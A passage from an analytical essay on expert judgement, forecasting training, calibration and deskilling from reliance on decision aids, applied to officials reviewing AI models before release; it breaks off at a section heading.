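Kahneman recommended replacing judgement with a rule only where the task is fairly simple. His example was the Apgar score, a short checklist doctors use to assess newborns. For harder decisions he preferred to discipline judgement by delaying intuition, which meant splitting the decision into parts, assessing each separately on the facts, and forming an overall impression only at the end. A group reviewing an AI model might have one person rate its ability to attack networks, another the strength of its safeguards, and a third the likely arrival of rivals, before anyone argued for or against release.

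People may resist even this much structure. American sentencing guidelines, introduced in 1984, reduced the variation in sentences between judges. After the guidelines became advisory in 2005, the variation returned to roughly its old level, and judges were happier. Kahneman took this as a warning that professionals will sabotage a procedure if it makes them feel they no longer do intellectual work.

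### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist and political scientist Philip Tetlock tested experts on politics, a field far removed from students' grades and patients' diagnoses. He did so after sitting on a committee about American-Soviet relations in 1984 and hearing famous experts confidently contradict one another. As *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) recounts, he recruited 284 experts with an average of more than 12 years' experience and asked them for numerical forecasts.

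The project ran for almost 20 years. Collins describes the method in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was. Tetlock then scored their calibration and their discrimination, a measure that rewards high probabilities for what happens and low ones for what doesn't.

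Tetlock compared the experts with several alternatives. The crudest, nicknamed the dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave each outcome an equal chance. Another predicted more of the same, and others were formal statistical models. Writing with the journalist Dan Gardner in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he reported that the average expert, over some 28,000 predictions, did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than the more-of-the-same rule. The statistical models beat everyone. Experts also struggled to predict events in their own fields better than specialists from other fields did.

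*Long range subjective probability* (2016), a later paper about the study, rejects the common retelling of it as proof that experts know nothing. Collins points out that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the test was hard on experts. The questions were difficult and the answer options were all plausible, so experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones. They may also have answered quickly, since nothing was at stake. These points explain why the chimpanzee came so close to the experts, but they are a weaker excuse for the experts' loss to a rule that anybody could apply in seconds.

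The experts who did better differed from the rest in how they thought, not in their politics or qualifications. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book on the study, Tetlock concludes that "What experts think matters far less than how they think." He borrowed his names for the two styles from Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything and speak with great confidence, while foxes draw on many ideas and often say "however". Foxes did better on both measures, and hedgehogs did worse than the chimpanzee. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19%.

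The foxes somewhat resemble Berlin's good statesmen, who take in many shifting facts at once. That helps the defenders of practical wisdom only a little, because the foxes still lost to the statistical models. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. The hedgehogs had different big ideas, and averaging cancelled out many of their errors.

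Breaking a problem into parts can look rigorous and still make good forecasters worse, which should worry people who want to discipline judgement this way. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to split apart, then had them put probabilities on many detailed paths to each outcome. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 for the foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to total 1, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. Rating separate features of an AI model is a different exercise from imagining separate futures, so the result may not apply directly to it.

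### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should predict that he will stay at home. Broken legs are so rare that the formula leaves them out. In a model review, the equivalent might be news that thieves have copied the model and can strip out its safeguards, in which case a high score for those safeguards would hardly matter.

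The usual reply is that people think they see exceptions like the broken leg more often than they occur. Dawes noted that exceptions are memorable, so someone who once met a brilliant student with poor test scores gives that student more weight than hundreds of ordinary cases. He also described a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made "obvious errors", although to his knowledge nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

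Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and in four of the other 20 the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. If she overrides it only in those four, she gets 84 right. Suppose she also overrides it in 16 cases that merely feel unusual, and the formula was right in 12 of them. She then gains four more cases but loses 12, and ends up with 76 right, fewer than the 80 the formula gets on its own.

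Overriding a formula is safest when the reviewer can name a fact that the formula leaves out, check that fact and explain why it changes the answer. A sense that the case is special is not enough. A later section examines the evidence on how well people keep to such limits, using the example of judges and risk scores.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote their 2009 paper together, but they mostly agreed.

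Klein's best-known subjects were fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they saw a fault. Other researchers studied nurses who could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests confirmed them, but could not at first explain how. By questioning the nurses about particular cases, the researchers identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature, and used them to train new nurses. So it may be possible to write down part of a skill even when the people who have it cannot describe it, which weakens the case for treating every good hunch as something rules cannot capture.

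Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to indicate reliably what is happening or what will happen next, and the person must have had enough chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Confidence is a poor guide in either case, so a minister with two confident advisers should ask where each could have learned the skill and how they would have discovered their mistakes.

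Kahneman and Klein's general explanation is that people miss weak signs or use them inconsistently, while a formula gains a little accuracy from them every time. This fits Tetlock's results better than their view that the environment offers practically nothing to learn from for long-term political forecasts. That view goes too far if it covers Tetlock's questions, most of which looked one to five years ahead. His statistical models beat both chance and the experts, which they could not have done if there had been nothing to predict.

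Both conditions are usually weak in technology policy. New models differ from old ones, and attackers and developers change their behaviour in response to what regulators do. Feedback comes late, if at all, and can mislead. An official who delays a model and then sees no attack may take this as proof that she was right, though the model might have been harmless. Kahneman and Klein describe a more extreme case, an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

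The conditions can differ from one part of a job to another, though. A tester who tries to get round a model's safeguards learns within minutes whether an attempt has worked. After thousands of attempts, her hunch about where to look next deserves some trust, but her hunch about how criminals will use the model in two years does not, even if it feels just as certain. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the norm among professionals.

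### Formulas without past cases

Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for replacing unreliable intuition with a formula: the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. The review of frontier models fails to meet most of these. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases per variable before they predict better than equal weights. A formula with six fitted weights would therefore need 90 to 120 reviewed models whose consequences were known. By the time officials had that many, the early cases would describe obsolete technology.

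Equal weights need no record of outcomes. Dawes describes how they helped in a dispute over technology. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch from standard to hollow-point bullets, which they expected to stop an attacker more reliably. Civil liberties groups objected that hollow-point bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for the bullet it preferred.

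Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how well each bullet achieved it. The policy makers named three aims, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three without having to say which mattered most. Since the policy makers could not agree on how to weight the aims, Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council and the other parties accepted it.

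Much of the credit belongs to separating what Vickers called value judgements from reality judgements. Dawes points out in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

Officials could divide a model review in the same way, but they would face two difficulties that did not arise in Denver. Ballistics experts understood how bullets behave, but nobody knows all the features of a model that affect the risk of harm, and it is not always clear whether a feature raises or lowers that risk. For instance, publishing a software flaw that a model has found may help defenders more than attackers, or the reverse. A formula with equal weights can tolerate errors in the size of a weight, but not in whether the weight should be positive or negative.

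Adding scores can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose reviewers score a model's power to do damage and the weakness of its safeguards, each from 0 to 10. A harmless model with no safeguards gets 0 + 10 = 10, and a fairly dangerous model with mediocre safeguards gets the same total from 5 + 5. Multiplying the scores would give 0 and 25 instead, but someone has to understand the problem well enough to choose multiplication.

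A review office could start collecting the evidence it lacks by having reviewers record separate ratings and numerical forecasts for every model before release, and later recording what happened. It could eventually test a simple formula against the reviewers' own forecasts. The reviewers would also start to get the feedback they need to improve their intuition.

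## The view that judgement can be trained

Supporters of the third view think people can both practise judgement and be taught it, as long as someone measures how well they judge and tells them the results. Kant thought they could only practise it. The supporters accept much of the evidence that experts forecast badly, but they blame this partly on missing feedback. An official who never learns how often her confident claims were wrong has no reason to become less confident. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research that found good calibration among meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players and people betting on horses, all of whom repeatedly learn whether they were right.

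If judgement is a skill of this kind, people should keep it after training ends and be able to use it on questions the training did not cover.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In the tournament's first year, the project recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in building scenarios, or no training. The volunteers then put probabilities on events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could revise them until the question closed.

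The training took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour. Its main lesson was to start from a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events. On the Berlusconi question, a forecaster might first ask how often Italian prime ministers had lost office within a few months, then adjust for the latest news. The training also taught people to average estimates from different sources, to change their minds in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and to watch for overconfidence.

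Volunteers with probability training had better Brier scores than untrained volunteers, by 10% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. They were still more accurate at the end of each forecasting season, which lasted eight to ten months. But they could reread the module at any time, so they may not have remembered all of it.

Mellers and colleagues also put some volunteers into teams, and in the second year they put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The table gives average scores for that year. The project scored both possible answers to a yes-or-no question, which doubles the Brier score, so a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.50.

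| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training helped people who worked alone, but joining a team helped them more. Team members shared news and questioned one another's reasons, and a government office could arrange for its staff to do the same. Luck alone does not explain the superforecasters' lead, because lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average in their second year. But the superforecasters made nearly eight forecasts per question, while other volunteers made fewer than two, so part of their lead came from effort that a busy official might not be able to match.

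The experiment is better evidence for teaching than for feedback. Every volunteer could see her own Brier score, so feedback cannot explain why the trained group did better than the untrained one. Volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, which counts against the view that keeping score is enough. A possible reply is that a forecaster cannot work out which habit caused her errors from an average over dozens of questions, many of them open for months. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of prompt, clear feedback would explain why people learned so little from a year of such scores.

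The volunteers were also an unusual group. They all had degrees, and each had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to qualify. They chose which questions to answer and were paid the same however accurate they were. Officials usually have to answer the questions that ministers ask, and may look weak if they give a probability such as 60%. But they also know more about their subject and have access to secret information. The project showed that brief training helps educated people who like forecasting, but researchers still had to test whether it helps officials.

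### Overconfidence among officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 assessments made between 2015 and 2023 by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four defence colleges in North America and Europe. Each read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each statement was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, while others were forecasts.

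When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their mean Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. They had some knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier were true more often, but they were so overconfident that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about everything.

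Friedman also found that the officials were biased towards believing whatever statement they were asked to judge. For example, he asked half of a group for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should have added up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs the average total was 110%. An office reviewing an AI model could guard against this bias by asking some reviewers how likely the model's safeguards are to hold and others how likely they are to fail.

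These were quick survey answers, and officials take more care over real decisions. Friedman argues that first impressions still matter, because they influence later analysis and officials often have to decide in a hurry. The officials were more overconfident than the project's volunteers, but the surveys do not show that they are worse judges, because the volunteers could pick their questions, look things up and change their answers. When members of the public recruited online took the same survey as one of the college groups, they were about as overconfident as the officials.

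American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials in the study told Friedman that systematic feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

### Two minutes of information

Friedman could survey each official only once, so he could not give them feedback and retest them. Instead, he randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation before they started. They learned that earlier participants had been far too confident, saw a graph of the results and read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. This took about two minutes on average. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it.

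This is a useful gain for so little effort, but 91% of it came from the officials moving their answers closer to 50%. They did not get much better at telling true statements from false ones, and they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

Even perfect caution would have improved the officials' forecasts only to a limited extent. Their average penalty on the statements they called 90% likely was about 0.354. Saying 57% instead would have reduced it to 0.245, nearly a third lower but barely better than always saying 50%. To do much better, they would have had to learn more about the subject or use what they knew more skilfully.

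Caution is still valuable when a decision depends on it. If a minister will release a model only when its safeguards are at least 80% likely to hold, a reviewer who says 90% when the evidence supports 57% will lead the minister to release a model that should be held back. But a clerk could correct much of this overconfidence without training anybody, by moving every 90% halfway towards 50%. The answer would become 70%, and the average penalty would fall from 0.354 to about 0.262. Supporters of formulas could fairly ask why the reviewer needs a new skill.

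One answer is that the same correction would harm people with the opposite fault. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Advice to be more cautious would have made their forecasts worse. Somebody has to measure how a group errs before correcting it, and keep measuring because groups change. This need for measurement is a stronger argument for keeping records than the results of the two-minute exercise.

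### Boosts and nudges

Friedman says that researchers still need to find out which kinds of training last and which only prime people to think in a certain way for a short time. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff make a similar distinction between boosts and nudges. A boost, such as teaching reviewers to look for comparison classes, builds a competence that people can use for their own purposes. A nudge, such as giving reviewers a form with "delay release" already ticked, changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to choose a particular option, while leaving them free to choose another.

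Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling nudges and boosts apart by what happens when the intervention stops. It was probably a boost if the new behaviour persists, and a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour. By this test, the Good Judgment Project's module looks like a boost, though there is some doubt because people could reread it. Nobody knows whether the two-minute explanation was a nudge or a boost, because the officials answered the questions straight after reading it.

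A boost is a decision aid that cultivates judgement because it raises people's unaided skill. A nudge may improve a decision without raising that skill. That can be good enough when the better option is well known and people have no time to learn, but the nudge's designer has to know which option is better. Under deep uncertainty, the designer may understand the choice no better than the person being nudged. Boosts avoid this problem, but they also require people to be willing to learn and to keep using what they learned.

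### What Go players learned from machines

The board game Go provides a test of whether experts can learn from a machine that plays better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Programs that anyone could use for study followed in 2017. Players may not consult them during professional matches, so any improvement there is a gain in unaided skill.

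Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 Go games from 2015 to 2019. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. Before the programs became available, a professional's average move gave a chance of winning about 2.5 percentage points lower than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap was about 30% smaller. Players under about 27 improved most, and their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1% to 58.5%. The increase in wins matters because the program itself graded the moves, so a player who copied it would have got good grades automatically. An earlier program, weaker than the best humans, had produced no improvement, which suggests that players needed a better teacher and not merely more practice.

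The players may have understood the game better or simply memorised the program's moves. Some evidence favours memorising. Players chose the program's first choice more often than before, and they improved mainly in the opening, where the same positions come up in many games. Choi and colleagues' results for longer stretches of play imply that, between moves 31 and 180, the younger players' extra gain per move was only about a tenth of what it was in the first 30 moves. The researchers think instead that players improved most at the start because they had most to learn there, when the board is nearly empty and the possibilities are hardest to assess.

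Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, argue that Go players improved by understanding AI's moves rather than memorising them. They studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found little improvement in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see its moves but not how it evaluated them. Players improved markedly only after October 2017, when free programs began to show the winning chances of each option and the moves likely to follow. But these programs also provided an answer for any position a player entered, which gave players far more to memorise, so the timing fits both explanations.

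Shin and colleagues also found that professionals doing military service, who had no access to the programs, did not improve. *Computers and chess masters*, a later paper, treats this as a natural experiment showing that AI caused the gains. The comparison strengthens the case, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise. It cannot show what the other players had learned.

Good play in positions that players could not have prepared would be better evidence of understanding. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), a larger study of 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, provides some evidence of this kind. After the strong programs arrived, professionals more often played moves that nobody had recorded before, and these moves were linked to better decisions. Players might still have found them at home with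 a program's help. Shin and colleagues saw no clear improvement between moves 51 and 140, by which time most games have reached unfamiliar positions.

Beheim (2025) gives another reason not to exaggerate the new creativity. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, he analysed more than 118,000 games played since 1600 and found that the programs had only a modest and short-lived effect on which opening moves players chose. This is consistent with the finding about new moves, since a game can begin conventionally and become original at move 20. But he suggests that humans and programs are converging. If everyone studies with similar programs, they may come to make the same mistakes, which averaging their opinions would no longer cancel out.

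The programs cultivated skill that stayed with the players, though much of it was probably knowledge of openings, with some understanding mixed in. An official who reviews a new AI model is more like a player in the middle of the game, because her case differs from the ones she studied. She also has no teacher that is known to be right. A Go program can evaluate any move within seconds, but nobody can tell her how much delaying last month's model reduced the risk of an attack.

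### Questions without a score

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters received questions that American intelligence agencies considered relevant, each with a deadline and a definite answer, so they did not have to decide what to ask. One was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted as a "yes". Trained teams did worse on this question than untrained individuals, scoring 1.44 against 1.31 on a scale where 2 is the worst possible.

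A government worried about war between navies would have learned little from that death. The forecasters may have been right about the danger that mattered and still scored terribly because of the question's wording. Much of the work of reviewing an AI model is turning "is this safe to release?" into questions worth answering. A reviewer could forecast attacks on hospitals perfectly and still never think to ask about attacks on water companies.

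Even the most useful lesson in the training, the use of comparison classes, depends on this kind of judgement. Forecasts that volunteers explained by a comparison class tended to be more accurate, while the political principles in later versions of the module, such as considering the key players and institutions, showed no such benefit. People can practise choosing a comparison class, but no module can make that choice for them. A new AI model might belong with earlier AI releases, with the publication of hacking tools or with neither, and the choice could change the starting estimate several-fold.

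Neither the volunteers nor the officials had to make value judgements, but training in probability may still indirectly help people make them. Suppose two reviewers argue about a release, each thinking the other has misunderstood the danger. If they write down their estimates and both put the chance of a serious attack at 20%, they can see that they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and that more tests will not settle the disagreement. They would then need to discuss who would bear the harm and who would lose from a delay, which takes a different skill from forecasting.

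An office could test separately whether its training improved how officials frame problems. It could give trained and untrained officials the same safety report from a developer and ask each to list what they would need to know before release. Experienced outsiders could then rate the lists without knowing who wrote them. Their ratings would be opinions, so the office would need to have several people rate each list and check how far they agreed.

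## The view that relying on aids wears judgement away

If people acquire judgement through practice, they may lose it when they stop practising. People who hold the fourth view think decision aids cause this loss, and that good aids are more dangerous than bad ones because people rely on them more. They can accept that the aids improve most decisions, but they worry about what happens when an aid fails, and whether anyone will still be able to tell that it has.

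### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of the argument comes from Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied automated factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge pointed out that engineers who think human operators are unreliable still leave them every task that the engineers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

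Automation makes both tasks harder. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the practised operator may be a novice again. She also has to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Her knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

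Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Managers also ask the operator to check a computer they installed because it makes better decisions than she does. Bainbridge called this task impossible, which is slightly too strong, since people can often recognise a bad result they could not have prevented.

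Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator.

Policy work differs from running a plant in two ways. No alarm sounds when an aid gives an official bad advice, so she may never realise that she should take over. But she usually has days to think, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem-solvers when they are not under time pressure.

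### How an aid could weaken skill

The simplest way aids could wear judgement away is by reducing practice. Suppose an official used to write the options in briefs for ministers, and now edits options that an AI assistant drafts. She still reads about each issue, but she no longer works out which options exist, and after two years she may fail to notice that the assistant has left out a good one. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. It also treats this as the easiest kind of harm to repair, since people can resume the practice.

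An official can also lose feedback on her own views even if she works on as many cases as before. If a tool gives a model's safeguards an 80% chance of holding, her own estimate will probably be close to that. When the safeguards fail, she learns that the tool's estimate was too high, but not what she would have said without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. She can easily avoid this by writing down her own estimate first. The loss may also be small where feedback is slow and vague, since the Good Judgment Project's volunteers seem to have learned little even from a year of scores.

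Beginners may lose the tasks they would have learned from. A recruit at a regulator might spend her first year summarising replies to a public consultation, and learn from a senior colleague's corrections which complaints are serious. If AI writes the summaries, she never gets those corrections. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that organisations are most likely to hand such tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. Resuming practice cannot restore a skill the recruit never had, and the colleagues who could have taught her may have retired by the time anyone notices she lacks it.

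Finally, people may stop paying attention. An official who supervises an AI agent handling export licences might read its first ten requests for approval carefully and click through the next 200. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue", and argue that supervising AI wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The official will lose skill if she stops following cases closely enough to learn from them. Tiredness alone is not deskilling, because she may judge as well as ever after a rest. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is plausible, though some of their evidence about AI agents consists of users' own reports.

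### Moral deskilling

In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), the philosopher Shannon Vallor extends the argument to moral skill. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people become virtuous through practice. An honest person wants to tell the truth and has learned whom to tell, when and how. Moral deskilling is the loss of this practical knowledge when machines take over the decisions through which people acquire it. Vallor considers moral skill necessary for virtue but not sufficient, since a person who has it can still behave badly.

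One of Vallor's examples is software that defends government networks and launches counter-attacks against intruders. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that the software always chooses a proportionate response and that a human supervisor must approve each counter-attack. She then asks how the supervisor could become qualified to refuse one. People learn to make such decisions by making many of them and having experts correct their mistakes, but here the software has always made the decisions. The supervisor's approval would eventually stop being a real check on the software, even though the law still required it.

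Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and that losing it would matter even if machines produced better outcomes. She would therefore object to a supervisor never disagreeing with software, even if the software were perfect. Her position is consistent, but evidence about error rates cannot support or refute it. A government that wants human approval as a safeguard against mistakes needs a different argument, which depends on how often the software is wrong and whether the supervisor would notice.

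Vallor concedes that computers had so far seemed to give workers as much skill as they took away, because they freed workers from filing and copying. She also notes that templates and decision trees can replace moral reasoning without any automation. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd similarly treats institutional structures as a source of ethical deskilling. An AI tool may therefore replace little judgement in an office where staff already have to follow a checklist.

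In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026) apply Vallor's idea to military commanders and their staffs. They argue that deferring to AI becomes a habit just as deliberating does, even if the AI's advice is better than the commander's own view. They also think that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence. Their main case is Israel's use of AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but they do not try to establish whether it deskilled the officers involved.

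The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) describes a more conditional theory, by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues, of how generative AI affects managers' practical wisdom. In this theory, managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut. They stop asking questions, seeking other perspectives and learning from the people they deal with, and gradually lose the ability to understand a situation for themselves, which Lindebaum and colleagues call "epistemic de-skilling". Managers' judgement can improve instead when they know they will have to justify their decisions, because AI often cannot explain its answers satisfactorily and they must work out the reasons themselves.

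Officials who review AI models face both conditions, since they have a 30-day window and may later have to defend their decision. The theory would be more useful if it predicted which condition matters more. Its claim about accountability also depends on AI explaining itself badly. If the AI gives a fluent explanation, true or not, a manager can repeat it to her superiors without working anything out. Accountability would then improve her judgement only if her superiors asked questions that the AI had not already answered.

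### Institutions as accumulated judgement

In a Social Europe article about European public bodies, Šucha (2026) moves the argument from individuals to institutions. He argues that a ministry or regulator consists of human judgement rather than merely using it. Over decades, its staff learn which precedent fits an unusual case, which budget line hides a problem and which argument will persuade a particular minister. They pass on much of this by working together, because they cannot fully write it down.

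Šucha cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. He expects such savings to create pressure to employ fewer people, starting with the junior staff whose work AI can most easily match. The institution keeps producing briefs and rulings, so its managers see no problem. Eventually it can produce them only with AI, and too few people remain who could recognise a confidently worded, well-presented mistake.

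The loss stays hidden because institutions measure output, and AI keeps output up. Nobody is responsible for the loss. A manager who automates a team meets her budget target this year, while the loss affects whoever runs the institution later. Šucha adds that the EU's AI Act assesses systems one at a time, so it misses the combined effect of dozens of tools that each look harmless, much as testing each source of pollution separately would miss the total.

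The trial supports only the first step of this argument, because saving time does not necessarily mean losing skill. A ministry could use the 26 minutes for training. Šucha also says too little about bad judgement, which institutions accumulate as well. The American officials who saw another Munich in every concession had learned that lesson from long experience, and their successors would have been better off without it. Šucha's explanation of why nobody notices the loss is more convincing. *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling in medical training as easy to detect because assessments reveal it, but most ministries do not regularly test their staff without AI.

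Šucha's first remedy is for institutions to start periodically testing what their people can do without AI and tracking the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance, which he calls a "dependency index". In the earlier example of the reviewer who looks for flaws in models' safeguards, the index would have risen from 20 points (90 flaws with the tool and 70 without) to 35 (90 and 55). But the gap alone can mislead. If a better tool raised her aided score to 98 and she still found 70 without it, the index would rise to 28 although she had lost no skill. If both scores fell by ten points, the index would not change. An office should therefore publish both scores and compare the unaided one with its past level.

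His second remedy is to decide in advance which tasks AI may take over and which judgements it must never replace. He considers AI safe for screening sources, sorting them by urgency and making forecasts that people check every day against what happened. He would not let it draft the options in a ministerial brief, because the wording affects which policies seem possible and no later result shows whether the wording was right.

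This boundary conflicts with his warning about junior staff, because beginners learn from work like screening sources. An office that handed all its screening to AI would respect the boundary but still lose its future experts. Instead, recruits could screen one batch in ten by hand and compare their choices with the AI's, much like Bainbridge's short spell of manual control in every shift.

### A model of skill and delegation

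Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn the argument into a mathematical model. Let *s* be a person's unaided skill at some task, from 0 to 1, and *d* the share of tasks she delegates to AI. Let *k* be the strength of forgetting compared with learning. In the simplest version, *d* is fixed and skill changes at the rate

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − *kds*].

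The first term in the square brackets is the gain from practice, which is larger when she does more tasks herself and has more left to learn. The second is the loss from disuse, which is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) keeps skill between 0 and 1. Skill stops changing when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

*s* = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + *kd*).

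| Share of tasks delegated | Final skill if forgetting is weak (*k* = 0.1) | Final skill if forgetting is strong (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.11 |

Delegation always leads to a lower final level than working alone, but the difference may be trivial or severe depending on *k*. A beginner who starts below the final level still improves, though less than she could have. Huang and Vishnoi use *k* = 2 as an illustration, not as an estimate of how fast real people forget.

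In the full model, people also adjust how much they delegate, handing over more while the AI outperforms them and less once they outperform it. Suppose a person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and *k* is 2. If she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, practice outweighs disuse, so she overtakes the AI and eventually works alone. If she starts at 40%, she falls behind the AI, relies on it more and ends up delegating everything. The tipping point is one-third of her tasks. A more capable AI makes full delegation more likely, because people need more skill to outperform it.

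The model's bleakest results depend on the assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone eventually reaches perfect skill, so a person who delegates everything to an imperfect AI must end up performing worse. Kahneman and Klein's work suggests that this is false for long-range political forecasts, where practice teaches people little. Another assumption, in the basic version, is that people learn nothing from the AI's work. When Huang and Vishnoi let people study that work, someone who delegates everything keeps a skill of *ba*/(*b* + *k*), where *a* is the AI's skill, *b* is how strongly she learns from it and *k* is how strongly she forgets. If the AI's skill is 0.9 and learning is five times as strong as forgetting, her skill is 0.75. The model therefore allows for people who learn from a superior machine, as Go players did.

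*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who are less skilled than the AI, learn from it when it works and get practice when it fails. The most they can learn in one period is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance that the AI works. That product is 0.25 for an AI that works half the time, 0.09 at 90% reliability and about 0.01 at 99%. These figures quantify Bainbridge's last irony. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model people's ability to reason about new problems separately from their accumulated knowledge. Both can decline, both can improve, or one can improve while the other declines, depending on the effects the researchers assume AI has. They know of no multi-year data on AI users that could show which assumptions are right.

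### Skills that nobody misses

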